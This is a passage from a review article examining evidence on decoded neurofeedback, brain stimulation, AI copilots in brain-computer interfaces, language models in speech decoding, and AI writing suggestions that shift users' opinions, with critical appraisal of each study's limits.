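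A cheaper way of recording would remove part of this obstacle. In *Improving interference control without conflict exposure*, Zeng, Xing and colleagues (2025) tried to improve people's ability to ignore distracting information, using decoders built from functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the scalp to measure changes in the blood. They gave 20 people decoded neurofeedback and 25 a sham version, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who was in which group. The equipment is far more portable than an fMRI scanner, but the light reaches only the outer part of the brain, so it could not read the activity in the cingulate cortex that Shibata and colleagues used.

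### Trials for phobias

Researchers have since tested decoded neurofeedback as a treatment, mainly for fear. The standard treatment for a phobia is exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear. It works well, but many patients refuse it or drop out because it is unpleasant. With neurofeedback, researchers could reward the brain activity that represents a spider, for example, without the patient seeing or consciously thinking of one.

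*A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (Cushing, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on people who feared at least two kinds of animal. A computer selected one animal for training and another for comparison, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. To avoid showing participants the animals they feared, the team used scans of 22 people without phobias to learn what brain activity those animals evoke. Both groups had seen the same thousands of pictures of other animals and objects. By comparing the groups' responses to these pictures, the software could translate the activity that a spider, for example, evoked in people without phobias into the patterns of a participant's brain.

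The participants had one, three or five training sessions. Before and after training, the researchers measured how strongly the amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to threats, reacted to pictures of the feared animals. Its response to the animal targeted in training fell significantly, and by significantly more than its response to the comparison animal (p = 0.033).

However, the amygdala's response to the untrained animal also fell, by almost three quarters as much as its response to the trained one, although this smaller drop was not statistically significant. After training, the two responses were about equal. For training, the computer had picked the phobia that the decoder recognised best, and the response to that animal was somewhat higher at the start. This initial difference was not significant, but an unusually high measurement tends to be followed by a lower one, which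 could explain part of the larger fall.

Participants did not report feeling less afraid. Their average fear rating for the trained animal did not change significantly, going from 3.63 before training to 3.87 afterwards. Cushing and colleagues had predicted this because an earlier study had found the same result. They suggest that the pictures may have been too mild to cause much fear, or that the conscious feeling of fear depends on different brain mechanisms from the automatic response. Either way, the result is a reason not to treat a change in a brain signal as a change in what a person feels.

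The trial also fell short of its planned 30 participants. The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted recruitment, and the main analysis included 18, too few to compare the effects of one, three and five sessions. The trial had no separate placebo group and no later visit to check whether the effect lasted.

In a letter to the journal, Sithara and colleagues objected that the amygdala's response had increased in a third of the participants, and that the largest improvements came from outliers. Cushing and colleagues replied in *Response to: Examining the therapeutic potential and risks of multivoxel neuroreinforcement for specific phobias* (2025) that none of these increases was significant and that the main result held without the participant who had improved most. This is a reasonable defence of the group's average result, but a trial of 18 people could not reliably detect whether training makes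 some people worse.

A larger trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, is meant to fill several of these gaps. UCLA's *Unconscious Reduction of Fear Through Decoded Neuro-reinforcement* lists a follow-up after four weeks, a comparison of three amounts of training, and tests of whether participants approach or avoid the animals they fear. PlainTrial's entry for the trial lists a target of 60 participants and a status of still recruiting.

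### Trials for pain and trauma

An experiment on pain did find a link with what people felt. Berman, Cushing and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating subjective pain perception with decoded Montreal Neurological Institute-space neurofeedback*, used a decoder that other researchers had trained on different people, which avoided the long scans needed to build one for each participant. The decoder uses a pattern of brain activity to estimate the part of pain that the strength of the stimulus does not explain, including the effects of expectation. The team randomly assigned 16 healthy people to earn money for either lowering or raising this activity.

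The nine people in the first group learned to lower their pain-related brain activity over several days, but the seven in the other group did not learn to raise theirs. Among the nine, those who lowered it more also gave lower pain ratings when the researchers applied heat to their arms. Expectation probably does not explain the difference between the groups, because most people in both groups believed they were lowering their pain-related activity.

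However, this is a relationship within a group of nine, and it does not show that the group as a whole felt less pain. Before each round of pain tests, Berman and colleagues adjusted the heat so that it would feel like about 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. They readjusted it after three days of training, so if the training had made people less sensitive to pain in general, the adjustment would have hidden part of the effect.

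Evidence from other kinds of neurofeedback for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) also suggests caution about the link between brain signals and symptoms. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms* covers two studies in which patients learned to lower an EEG-based estimate of their amygdala activity. In both, patients' success at lowering it did not correlate with how much their symptoms improved.

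*PTSD therapy with fMRI-decoded neurofeedback bypassing conscious exposure* (Chiba, Ide and colleagues, July 2025) describes a plan for a more rigorous test of decoded neurofeedback. The researchers propose to treat 58 women who developed PTSD after violence by men. To build the decoder, they will show an angry male face to one eye while bright, flashing patterns in the other eye keep the patient from noticing it. Each patient will have both real training and a control version that rewards activity unrelated to fear, six months apart and in random order. The researchers defined success in advance as a drop of at least 10 points on a standard clinical scale. They will also check whether any benefit lasts two months.

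The trial may also help explain how the method works. Repeatedly activating the pattern for a feared face may work like exposure therapy, so that the brain learns that nothing bad follows, or the brain may come to associate the face with the money the patient earns. Chiba and colleagues plan to compare activity in the brain's fear and reward circuits to see which explanation fits better. The difference matters beyond PTSD because a system that works by attaching rewards to things could in principle make neutral things attractive as well as frightening things bearable.

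Chiba and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence so far comes from laboratory settings and small numbers of patients, including only four with PTSD. Much of it also comes from an overlapping group of researchers. Mitsuo Kawato, of the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International in Japan, co-authored the papers on faces, confidence, phobias and pain, as well as the plan for the PTSD trial. Cushing and colleagues disclose that he is an inventor of related patents that the institute owns. These ties make independent replication more important, though they are no reason to dismiss the results. The clinical trials cannot replicate the face experiment, because they test fear and pain, not whether training changes what people like.

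### Pictures chosen by their effect on the brain

In neurofeedback, the person has to find the brain activity that earns the reward. A system that chooses pictures by their effect on the brain does the searching itself. Researchers first developed this approach in animals. In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo designed images that made chosen neurons in monkeys' visual cortex fire strongly, using an artificial neural network that predicts how neurons respond to pictures. Li and colleagues, who developed the MindPilot system, note that such work usually needed implanted electrodes and aimed at low-level neural activity instead of mental states.

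MindPilot works with EEG and treats the brain as a black box, which means that it learns only how the brain responds to each picture and not why. In one version, it starts with ten random pictures from a collection of 600. It compares the EEG response to each picture with the target response and then updates the scores of the best matches:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × similarity to the target

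If a picture has a score of 0.50 and its latest response has a similarity of 0.90, its score rises to 0.54. The step is small so that one noisy EEG reading changes little. The system then passes some of the reward on to pictures that look similar or show similar things. If a picture of a dog scores well, other dogs become more likely to appear. Finally, the system turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next set of pictures at random. A picture with a score of 0.54 is only about 4% more likely to appear than one with 0.50, so the system keeps exploring for some time.

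A second version can create pictures that are not in the collection. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, uses the model to predict which changes to a picture would raise its score, and has an image generator produce the changed picture. It also combines features of high-scoring pictures and adds random variations.

Li and colleagues ran most of their tests on software that predicts a person's EEG, because recording from real people takes much longer. In these simulations, the search raised the average similarity to the target from 0.60 for random pictures to 0.85 at the best step. But the software was only a rough substitute for a real brain. Its best predictions had an average correlation of 0.34 with real EEG, and noise in the recordings limited even a very good model to about 0.39.

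The tests with ten real participants had weaker controls. The main text of the paper describes no comparison with random pictures or sham feedback in the human tasks, so it is unclear how much of the rise in similarity ratings in the memorised-picture task came from the search and how much from participants getting used to the task. Because of poor recordings, the researchers also excluded four of the ten participants from their analysis of how EEG scores related to ratings, and they report no numerical threshold for doing so.

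The mood task is more relevant to the question of influence, but participants' own ratings guided the search, so it would have worked just as well without electrodes. Researchers could test whether the search had adapted to the individual by showing each participant a sequence the system had chosen for someone else. If their ratings rose just as much, the system would only have found pictures that most people enjoy.

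Producing a target EEG response would not guarantee a particular experience. Li and colleagues point out that very different pictures can produce similar EEG responses. A system could therefore reach its target signal with a picture that makes the person feel something other than what was intended, and EEG alone might not reveal the difference.

### Electrical stimulation that changes choices

Electrical stimulation acts on neurons directly, without a picture or any effort by the person. It can change which option an animal chooses. In an experiment that Santacruz and colleagues published in 2017, monkeys chose between images on a screen while the researchers stimulated the caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum involved in learning from reward. When the researchers paired the stimulation with a particular image, the monkeys chose that image more often, regardless of the movement needed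 to select it. A model in which stimulation raised the image's value best explained the choices.

This is more direct evidence than a change in ratings, because the monkeys acted on the altered value. But the researchers selected the image and decided when to stimulate, so the experiment does not show that a device could learn to do this by itself. The monkeys also cannot report whether they like the image more or have only learned that choosing it brings a pleasant effect.

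In *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, neural engineer Kozai (2026) argues that stimulation is far too crude to control someone's mind. Kozai compares normal communication in the brain to one office in a building sending a request to another and getting an answer, and stimulation to putting an electrical charge on the wires in the walls. Lights flicker and speakers crackle in every office on the circuit. Everyone notices something happened, but nobody knows who sent the message or what it means.

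Kozai supports this with evidence from touch and vision, where people can describe what stimulation feels like. When researchers stimulate the part of the brain that represents the hand, one electrode may cause a buzzing feeling, the next a tapping and another a sense of cold. A stronger current makes the feeling stronger but no more natural. Stimulating the visual cortex produces spots of light or darkness that do not combine into a face. It can take months to get a single electrode to produce one such sensation. A convincing artificial world would require millions of electrodes across all the sensory areas, which would not fit in the skull without destroying or displacing much of the brain.

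This is a strong reason to doubt that stimulation can implant specific thoughts or scenes. A belief about a particular politician, for example, presumably depends on activity in a great many neurons, and nobody knows which ones to stimulate or in what order. It is a weaker reason to doubt that stimulation can change what someone wants, because that may not require a detailed message. In the monkey experiment, the image was already on the screen and the stimulation only had to make it more valuable to the monkey, so a crude pulse could work if it came at the right time. The patient with depression who went into remission with an implant that responded to a mood-related rhythm suggests that stimulation can also affect mood without conveying any information.

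To favour one option in this way, a device would need an electrode in a suitable part of the brain and a way to detect when the user was considering that option. The electrode requires surgery, and the implants that restore movement or speech record from the cortex, not the caudate nucleus. The second requirement would be easier to meet for a device that also displays the options, since it controls what is on the screen.

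## Experiments with AI that completes a user's movements or sentences

AI assistance can change an action without changing the user's brain activity, for example by steering a cursor the last few centimetres to a target or turning uncertain speech sounds into a sentence. Even the user can't always tell whether the result is what they intended or what the system predicted.

### How shared control blends two commands

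In shared control, a person and an AI steer the same device. Some systems hand over completely. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes designs in which the BCI detects a mental state, such as an imagined movement, and then starts a fully pre-programmed action. Other systems blend the two commands from moment to moment. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, give a common formula:

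executed command = α × (AI's command) + (1 − α) × (user's command)

The user has full control when α is 0, and the AI has full control when α is 1. Many systems raise α as the AI becomes more confident about the goal.

In a hypothetical example, a man wants the cup to the left of a robotic hand, but the AI predicts that he wants the glass to the right. His brain signal is noisy, so the decoder produces only half speed to the left (−0.5). The AI's command is full speed to the right (+1).

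| AI's share (α) | Executed command | Direction of the hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Left, towards the cup |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | Left, more slowly |
| 0.4 | +0.1 | Right, towards the glass |
| 0.6 | +0.4 | Right, faster |

The hand changes direction once the AI's weight, α, passes one third. The AI can determine the hand's direction with less than half the weight because the decoded command is weak. Collier and colleagues avoided this in their own system by blending only the directions of the two commands. The user's joystick set the speed, so the arm stayed still unless the user moved the joystick.

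### AI copilots for a cursor and a robotic arm

Johannes Lee, Sangjoon Lee and colleagues at UCLA tested AI "copilots" with a BCI in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). Their 2024 preprint, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, describes the experiments at length. Three healthy participants and one man paralysed from the waist down wore EEG caps. The healthy participants moved their hands or feet, and the paralysed man attempted to move his legs or kept still. The decoder turned four kinds of brain activity into movement left, right, up and down.

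In the cursor task, participants had to reach one of eight targets around the centre of the screen and stay on it for half a second. The team had trained the copilot in a simulation, with artificial decoder output, by rewarding it for moving the cursor towards the correct target. During the task, the copilot used the decoded velocities and the cursor's position to estimate the probability of each target, and pulled the cursor towards the likely ones. Because the copilot also influenced the cursor's position, a wrong early guess could in principle reinforce itself unless the user steered against it.

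The copilot raised the number of targets hit per minute by a factor of 2.3 for the healthy participants. For the paralysed man, the factor was 4.3 in the preprint and 3.9 in the published abstract, which is reproduced in *Brain-AI System Translates Thoughts Into Movement*. Most of the time saved came after the cursor reached the target, when the median time needed to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. Participants did not touch the target significantly sooner. The clearest benefit therefore came when there was already little doubt about where the user wanted to go.

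The robotic arm had a simpler copilot. A camera and an object-recognition model located coloured blocks and the crosses where they belonged. Participants steered the arm themselves, and the copilot picked up or put down a block whenever the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of a block or cross. Without the copilot, they had to hold the arm near the spot for four seconds to do either. The healthy participants succeeded in moving one block to one cross in 63 of 80 attempts with the copilot and 25 of 80 without it. The paralysed man succeeded in 10 of 32 attempts with it and none of 32 without it.

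Participants then moved four blocks to four crosses in a set order. The paralysed man took about six and a half minutes with the copilot. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he could not complete the arm task without it. The published trial counts include attempts without the copilot only for the one-block task. He failed that task 32 times, so he is very unlikely to have managed four blocks in a row.

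#### Errors about the goal

The team counted wrong pick-ups and placements in the four-block task. Participants could correct these errors, and 93% of the paralysed man's blocks and all of the healthy participants' blocks ended up in the right place. But the counts do not distinguish users' steering errors from the copilot's mistaken grabs. An arm that grasps automatically could pick up a block the user only meant to pass over.

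In four of the paralysed man's seven four-block trials, the copilot chose among nearby objects by scoring their distance and the direction of his decoded movement. The supplement describes three errors caused by this rule. Once, the arm picked up the wrong block. Twice, it failed to put a block down on a cross it had reached. The errors caused delays of about 5 to 18 seconds.

Lee and colleagues note that in the cursor task, the copilot inferred the goal correctly on every successful trial. This is true by definition, because a trial succeeded only if the cursor reached the correct target. To find out how often the copilot pulled the cursor the wrong way, the team would have to compare its estimates with the true target throughout every trial, including the failures.

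Neither the preprint's results nor the published supplement includes a measure of the sense of agency, though the preprint warns that shared autonomy may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them. The results also come from a selected group. The team tested two more people with paraplegia but did not continue with them when the decoder could not read their attempted leg movements well.

### What happens when the AI does more

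*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) compared three amounts of assistance and measured agency. Thirty healthy people worked in pairs, each controlling a robot in a simulated kitchen. Each pair had ten minutes to serve each person an assigned meal and drink.

With assisted teleoperation, participants steered the robot with their gaze and looked at an object to select it. They used imagined movements, decoded from EEG, to choose between picking it up and putting it down. With shared autonomy, they looked at a place in the kitchen and the robot drove there by itself. In both modes, they could clench their jaw to cancel a wrongly decoded choice. With full automation, they used only EEG to choose between two drinks and two meals, and the robot did everything else.

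| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Tasks that ran out of time | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Remaining failures | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average completion time | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 seconds | 143 seconds | 17 seconds |

Douglas and colleagues counted a task as failed if it ran out of time or the robot delivered a wrong item, so the remaining failures must have been wrong items. Under full automation, the robot delivered a wrong item in a third of tasks. The likely cause is the EEG decoder, which was right only 59% of the time in offline tests, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The fully automated robot acted on the decoder's output without giving the user a chance to cancel. However, the difference in success between shared autonomy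 and full automation was not statistically significant, and full automation might have done better with gaze selection.

Participants still generally preferred full automation, and they rated it easiest to use and least tiring. The evidence only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that shared autonomy preserved users' sense of agency. Ratings of feeling in control differed across the three modes (p = 0.046), but no two modes differed significantly from each other. The comparison closest to significance favoured shared autonomy over full automation (p = 0.065). Ratings of helplessness did not differ significantly across the modes.

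Collier and colleagues found a clearer effect with 24 people who controlled a real robotic arm with a joystick. As the AI's share of control rose, participants agreed less with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." The arm also took shorter paths, and people tended to report more agency on attempts with longer paths (a correlation of 0.52). The AI was programmed with the position of the object the participant had been asked to grasp, so people can feel less in control even when the AI has the right goal.

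Most participants noticed when the AI's share differed by 0.2 between two attempts, but most judged the attempts equal when it differed by 0.1. A developer might therefore be able to raise the AI's share gradually without users noticing, although the experiment tested only pairs of attempts, not a gradual rise.

When Collier and colleagues let participants set the AI's share of control with a dial that started at 0.5, the average setting was close to 0.5 in 54% of attempts. In two thirds of attempts, participants didn't move the dial while the arm was in use. They may have liked the setting or found it too much trouble to adjust. If the second explanation is right, the manufacturer's default would often determine how much control a user keeps.

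Healthy volunteers may not want the same things as people with paralysis. Collier and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive robot for three weeks. Participants needed significantly less effort when the robot was fully autonomous, but on average they were more satisfied with manual control. Someone who depends on a robot for every drink may value control more than a volunteer who uses it for an afternoon, but may also value it less, especially if they tire quickly.

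AI can give more assistance without reducing the user's control. *Artificial intelligence driven brain computer interfaces* describes a robotic arm that adjusted the AI's share of control according to the user's decoded intention and emotional state. Users reported less workload and a greater sense of agency, and they completed more tasks. *Brain controlled wheeled mobile robots* (2026) measured the rate at which the AI intruded on the user's control. A learned policy cut this rate by 58% compared with another control strategy and followed the path about equally well. Such measures are useful because they do not depend on whether the user noticed the intrusion.

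Many evaluations measure how users rate a system rather than how much of the work the AI does. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) reports a usability score of 77 out of 100 and low frustration among its users, who felt that they had performed well. Users could give such ratings whether they or the AI did most of the work.

### When people accept a machine's action as their own

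According to the comparator model, an influential theory of the sense of agency, the brain predicts the result of an action and compares it with what happens. A close match produces a feeling of control, and a noticeable mismatch weakens it. Collier and colleagues' joystick results fit this model, because participants reported less agency when the arm's direction differed more from the joystick's.

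Someone who pushes a joystick to the left can compare what they see with the feeling of their hand moving, but a BCI user who imagines moving left has no direct way to know what the decoder received. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015), Evans and colleagues tested whether this makes people more willing to accept false feedback. Volunteers controlled a BCI while the researchers altered the visual feedback so that it no longer matched the decoder's output.

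The mismatch usually reduced the sense of agency, as it does with ordinary movements. But when people were controlling the BCI poorly and the altered feedback corrected their error, their sense of agency could be high, and could even increase with the size of the correction.

This is close to what a copilot does when it straightens a path or holds a cursor on a target. A user may sincerely report being in control because the result matches the goal, even if a different brain signal would have produced the same result. The false feedback in the experiment moved towards what participants were trying to do, so the finding does not show they would accept an action they never wanted. The risk is greater when a user has only a vague goal, such as finding something to watch, because many results would seem to match it.

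Automation can have a similar effect without a BCI. Collier and colleagues cite several studies in which more automation improved people's sense of agency. In one, people credited themselves with improvements that came from assistance they knew about. Users may therefore misjudge their own contribution even when told that a copilot is active.

*Sense of agency for intracortical brain–machine interfaces* (Serino et al., 2022) reports an experiment with a man with tetraplegia who controlled movements through electrodes implanted in his motor cortex. The researchers made the feedback match or contradict the decoded command and asked whether he felt that he had caused the movement. Activity in his motor cortex reflected the feedback, its conflict with the command, and his sense of agency. The signals related to agency also affected how well the BCI worked.

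The experiment had only one participant, so the size of the effect in other people is unknown. But it suggests that a user's sense of agency can affect the brain activity the decoder reads. If assistance changes how much control a person feels, it may also change the activity the decoder reads next, and a decoder calibrated without assistance could perform differently once assistance is on.

### How a language model chooses between words

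Speech BCIs face a similar problem of weak evidence, because many sequences of words could fit the decoder's estimates of speech sounds. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) describes two ways of using a language model to choose among them. One published system used a neural network to re-rank complete candidate sentences. Another used an n-gram model, which estimates how likely a word is from the few words before it. In simplified form, both combine two numbers:

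score of a word = (how well it fits the neural activity) × (how likely it is in this context)

Suppose a woman in hospital tries to say "Please call my niece." The decoder identifies the first three words with high confidence, but it can't clearly distinguish "niece" from "nurse", which differ mainly in the vowel. The neural evidence favours "niece" by 0.55 to 0.45, but the language model rates "nurse" as more likely in this sentence, by 0.80 to 0.20. These numbers are also invented.

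| Neural evidence for "niece" | Score for "niece" | Score for "nurse" | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.55) | 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.11 | 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36 | "Nurse" |
| Strong (0.95) | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 | 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 | "Niece" |

When the neural evidence is weak, the system speaks the wrong word, and after rescaling the scores it would assign that word a probability of 77%. The system chooses "niece" only when the neural evidence for it exceeds 0.80. Real systems usually give the language model an adjustable weight and score whole sentences, but they make the same trade-off.

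The language model in this example is working properly. If its estimates are accurate, relying on them reduces the total number of errors. But the remaining errors tend to replace something unusual with something common, and the result still makes sense. A nurse who hears "Please call my nurse" has no reason to suspect a mistake. Users with an unusual vocabulary or something unexpected to say also get less help from the model.

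The language model has more influence when the decoder targets more abstract content. *From Neurons to Conversation* warns that when a BCI decodes meaning instead of sounds or movements, the model's predictions may outweigh the neural evidence. *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov, 2026) gives the example of a brain pattern associated with frustration, which a language model could turn into a request for help, a wish to change tasks or a complaint about physical discomfort, depending on the context. The paper is conceptual and does not test such a system. Users of current speech implants, by contrast, attempt particular words and can check whether those words appear.

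*End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* explores decoding letters directly, without a separate language model, because large language models need memory and slow the output. Decoding the same recordings with and without the language model, a version of the test that Nagarajan proposes, would show which words came from that model. Even without a separate model, however, a decoder trained on sentences could learn common letter sequences and favor them in its output.

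### Error rates and authorship

Speech BCIs have improved greatly for some users. The table's figures come from the papers on end-to-end and speech decoding and from two 2026 reviews, *Brain-to-Language Decoding* and *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Its error rates count substituted, missing and added words.

| Year | User | Vocabulary | Word error rate |
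|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Person unable to speak after a brainstem stroke | 50 words | 25.6% |
| 2023 | Person with ALS | 125,000 words | 23.8% |
| 2023 | Person attempting silent speech | 1,024 words | 25.5% |
| 2024 | The man with ALS studied by Card and colleagues | 125,000 words | 2.5% |
| 2026 | The same man | 125,000 words | 0.8% |
| 2026 | Locked-in person on a ventilator | 50 words | 22% |
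| 2026 | The same locked-in person | Unrestricted | 48% in the best block |

With an error rate of 0.8%, the man with ALS would get about one wrong word every two minutes at his average speed of 56 words a minute. The 0.8% rate comes from sentences he was asked to copy. In an earlier test of his own conversation, the error rate was 3.7%, compared with 2.5% for copying. Nature Asia (2026) lists consistently high accuracy in natural conversation among the goals not yet reached.

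The locked-in person's results show that one excellent user does not represent everyone. This is also the situation in which a language model could have the most influence. When the neural evidence is poor, a stronger language model can make the output more readable without bringing it closer to what the user meant, and a locked-in person may have great difficulty correcting it.

A low error rate shows that the words match a prompt, but not whether users regard them as their own. The nearest evidence from daily use comes from Card and colleagues, whose participant labelled 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* points out that this figure includes sentences he had corrected, so it partly measures his corrections. He was also rating only accuracy, not authorship. He might accept a sentence with the right meaning but feel that he would never have put it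 that way.

Nagarajan proposes asking users to rate their authorship after each output, and predicts that when neural evidence is weak, more assistance may lead them to endorse the output less often. This prediction is untested, and the opposite is also plausible, because people who accept corrected movements as their own might accept a fluent sentence just as readily. A good test would compare the user's immediate rating with a second one, given after the system shows which words came mainly from the language model. If the second rating were much lower, the first would have reflected a sense of agency more than informed endorsement.

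### Replies written by a chatbot

A language model inside a speech decoder helps identify words the user has attempted. A chatbot can go further and suggest replies the user has not begun to say. Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, which he uses to control a computer cursor. In 2025 he described a chat app that listens to a conversation and uses Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to suggest responses. He picks one, and a synthetic copy of his former voice speaks it.

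Smith gave the example of a friend who wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses. The app suggested a bouquet of carrots, an idea Smith had not thought of but chose because he found it creative and funny. He also told *MIT Technology Review* that he had used Grok to draft answers to the magazine's questions and that he took responsibility for the content. Synchron has demonstrated a similar feature, in which an implant user chooses among replies generated by OpenAI's technology.

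Conversation often moves on while Smith is still composing a sentence, and the app's suggested replies let him take part in time. By the definition of autonomy used here, his choice to use one can be fully autonomous, since he knows where the words come from and endorses them. People already express themselves in words written by others when they send greetings cards or use speechwriters.

It is harder to tell whether the suggestions influence what Smith decides to say. The menu contains only replies the chatbot generated, and to say anything else he has to compose a sentence slowly with a cursor. His account shows that he endorsed particular replies. To measure the suggestions' influence, researchers would have to compare what he says with the app to what he would have said without it, or vary the suggestions at random.

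### Suggestions that shift a writer's opinions

Researchers have tested AI sentence completion with people who type normally. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from a language model set up to produce arguments either that social media is good or that it is bad.

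People who wrote with an opinionated assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for its side, according to independent judges who rated the posts. In a survey afterwards, the writers' stated opinions had also moved towards the assistant's position, but less than their writing had. Most people who used the assistant did not notice that it was biased.

The first result could come from convenience alone, because accepting a suggestion is quicker than writing a sentence. The survey result matters more for the question of influence because people answered when the assistant was no longer making suggestions, so their answers reflected a change in stated opinion and not just suggestions they had accepted.

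Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two preregistered experiments, in which 2,582 people wrote about contested social issues. Their attitudes again moved towards the position of the AI's suggestions. Warning them about possible bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The researchers could not fully explain it by the extra information in the suggestions. Writing with an AI that suggests an argument seems to affect people's attitudes in a way that only reading the argument does not, perhaps because people come to believe what they have helped to express.

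An assistant can also influence writers when nobody has set it up to favor an opinion. In a 2025 experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha found that AI suggestions led Indian participants to write in a more Western style and gave American participants larger gains in efficiency. The experiment measured writing style and content, so it does not show that the Indian participants' preferences changed.

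### Would BCI users be influenced in the same way?

Suggestions would probably influence what BCI users say at least as strongly as they influenced what people wrote in the writing experiments. A typist can reject a suggestion in a few seconds, but someone with a slow BCI may need a minute of tiring work to do so. BCI users would also see suggestions in most of their conversations, whereas the people in the experiments saw them during one task. If a company trained the suggestion model on acceptance rates, the influence could grow through what Nagarajan calls neuroadaptive overfitting.

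The effect on implant users' beliefs is less predictable. Participants in the writing experiments typed a whole argument, sometimes by adapting the assistant's sentences, and this active work may have helped to persuade them. Selecting a finished reply with a cursor takes less thought and might change implant users' views less. Many implant users have also lost the ability to speak, which gives them strong reasons to care whether the words are their own, and their families know them well enough to notice an uncharacteristic remark. The participants in the writing experiments were mostly strangers discussing public issues, with little personal stake in the text.

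The results from typing are most relevant to BCI users who choose from complete replies, as Smith does. The man with ALS can speak at 56 words a minute, so he has little need of ready-made replies. His language model selects among words that resemble what he attempted to say, and it has no setting for promoting a particular position. It could still favour common phrases, but it would be a poor tool for changing his opinion of social media.

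The existing experiments measured attitudes soon after writing, so they are better evidence that suggestions can change stated opinions than that they can shift preferences lastingly. Researchers could test for a lasting shift in consenting BCI users, even though there are few of them, by having each participant discuss many topics and randomly assigning slanted suggestions to some topics and balanced ones to others. They would ask for the participant's views beforehand and again several weeks later, with the suggestions switched off, and then reveal which topics had been slanted so that the participant could reconsider.

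## What people with adaptive implants experience

People live with an implant day and night, often for years, which is far longer than a writing experiment lasts. Most people with a closed-loop implant have it to treat an illness, and the device acts on their brain without waiting for a command. Researchers have interviewed some of them about control, mood and whether they still feel like themselves.

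### How the implants work

The US company NeuroPace's responsive neurostimulation (RNS) system treats epilepsy that starts in one or two known places in the brain. A surgeon mounts a small unit in the skull and places electrodes at the suspected source of the seizures or in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. When the recorded activity crosses a threshold, the unit delivers a brief pulse, usually within half a second. The FDA approved the system in 2013 for adults whose seizures persisted despite at least two drugs, according to *Emerging Trends in Neuromodulation for Treatment of Drug-Resistant Epilepsy*. Jones (2026) reports in *NeuroPace Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* that the company is now in talks with the agency about extending the approval to a form of generalised epilepsy.

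In the main trial, 191 adults received the implant, and researchers switched on stimulation in about half of them, chosen at random. *Closed-loop Neurostimulation* reports that seizures fell by 37.9% in the stimulated group over 12 weeks and that the trial met its goal for effectiveness. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation* reports reductions of about 44% after one year and 75% by the ninth. The later figures have no unstimulated comparison group, so changes in medication may account for some of the improvement.

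The system is also less selective than the term "closed-loop" suggests. Doctors first set it to interrupt seizures as they began. *Clinical trials of surgical neuromodulation therapies for epilepsy* reports that they now generally set it to respond to abnormal bursts of brain activity between seizures, so it stimulates frequently over long periods and may work much like ordinary deep brain stimulation.

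In deep brain stimulation (DBS) for Parkinson's disease, a wire carries current to a small structure that helps to control movement, usually the subthalamic nucleus. The constant version delivers the same current until someone changes the setting. The adaptive version measures the beta rhythm, activity at 13 to 30 hertz that tends to be strong when a patient is stiff and slow. A common design adjusts the current using two beta thresholds. If a clinician allows a range of 1.5 to 3 milliamps, the current rises towards 3 when beta activity is above the upper threshold, falls towards 1.5 when it is below the lower one, and stays the same when it is between them.

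The FDA approved US company Medtronic's adaptive system in February 2025. In Europe, Milan-based Newronika (2026) announced certification for its own system in July. Evidence that adapting the current helps is still limited. Lu and Miao cite one comparison in which five patients' movement improved 35% more with adaptive than with constant stimulation, and another in which 62 patients had similar control of their movements with both but fewer side effects with adaptive stimulation.

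Closed-loop stimulation for depression remains experimental. In the one patient Lu and Miao describe, the device detected fast activity in the amygdala and responded by stimulating the ventral striatum, an area involved in motivation, and the nerve fibres beside it. The researchers had fitted the signal and threshold to her. She said that the treatment had changed her "lens on life", according to Science News' *A custom brain implant lifted a woman’s severe depression*. She could have meant a new outlook or the return of the one she had before her depression.

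Machine learning plays little part in how these three devices decide when to stimulate. It played a much larger part in an experimental implant made by the Seattle company NeuroVista. This advisory implant predicted seizures and warned the patient, but did not stimulate the brain.

| Implant | What it detects | How it decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNS for epilepsy | Seizure-related activity | A threshold | FDA-approved |
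| Adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease | Beta rhythm | Two thresholds and a permitted range of current | On sale in Europe and the United States |
| Closed-loop DBS for depression | Activity linked to the patient's low mood | A threshold fitted to the patient | Experimental |
| Seizure-advisory implant | Patterns that precede a seizure | An algorithm trained on the patient's own recordings | Tested in 15 people |

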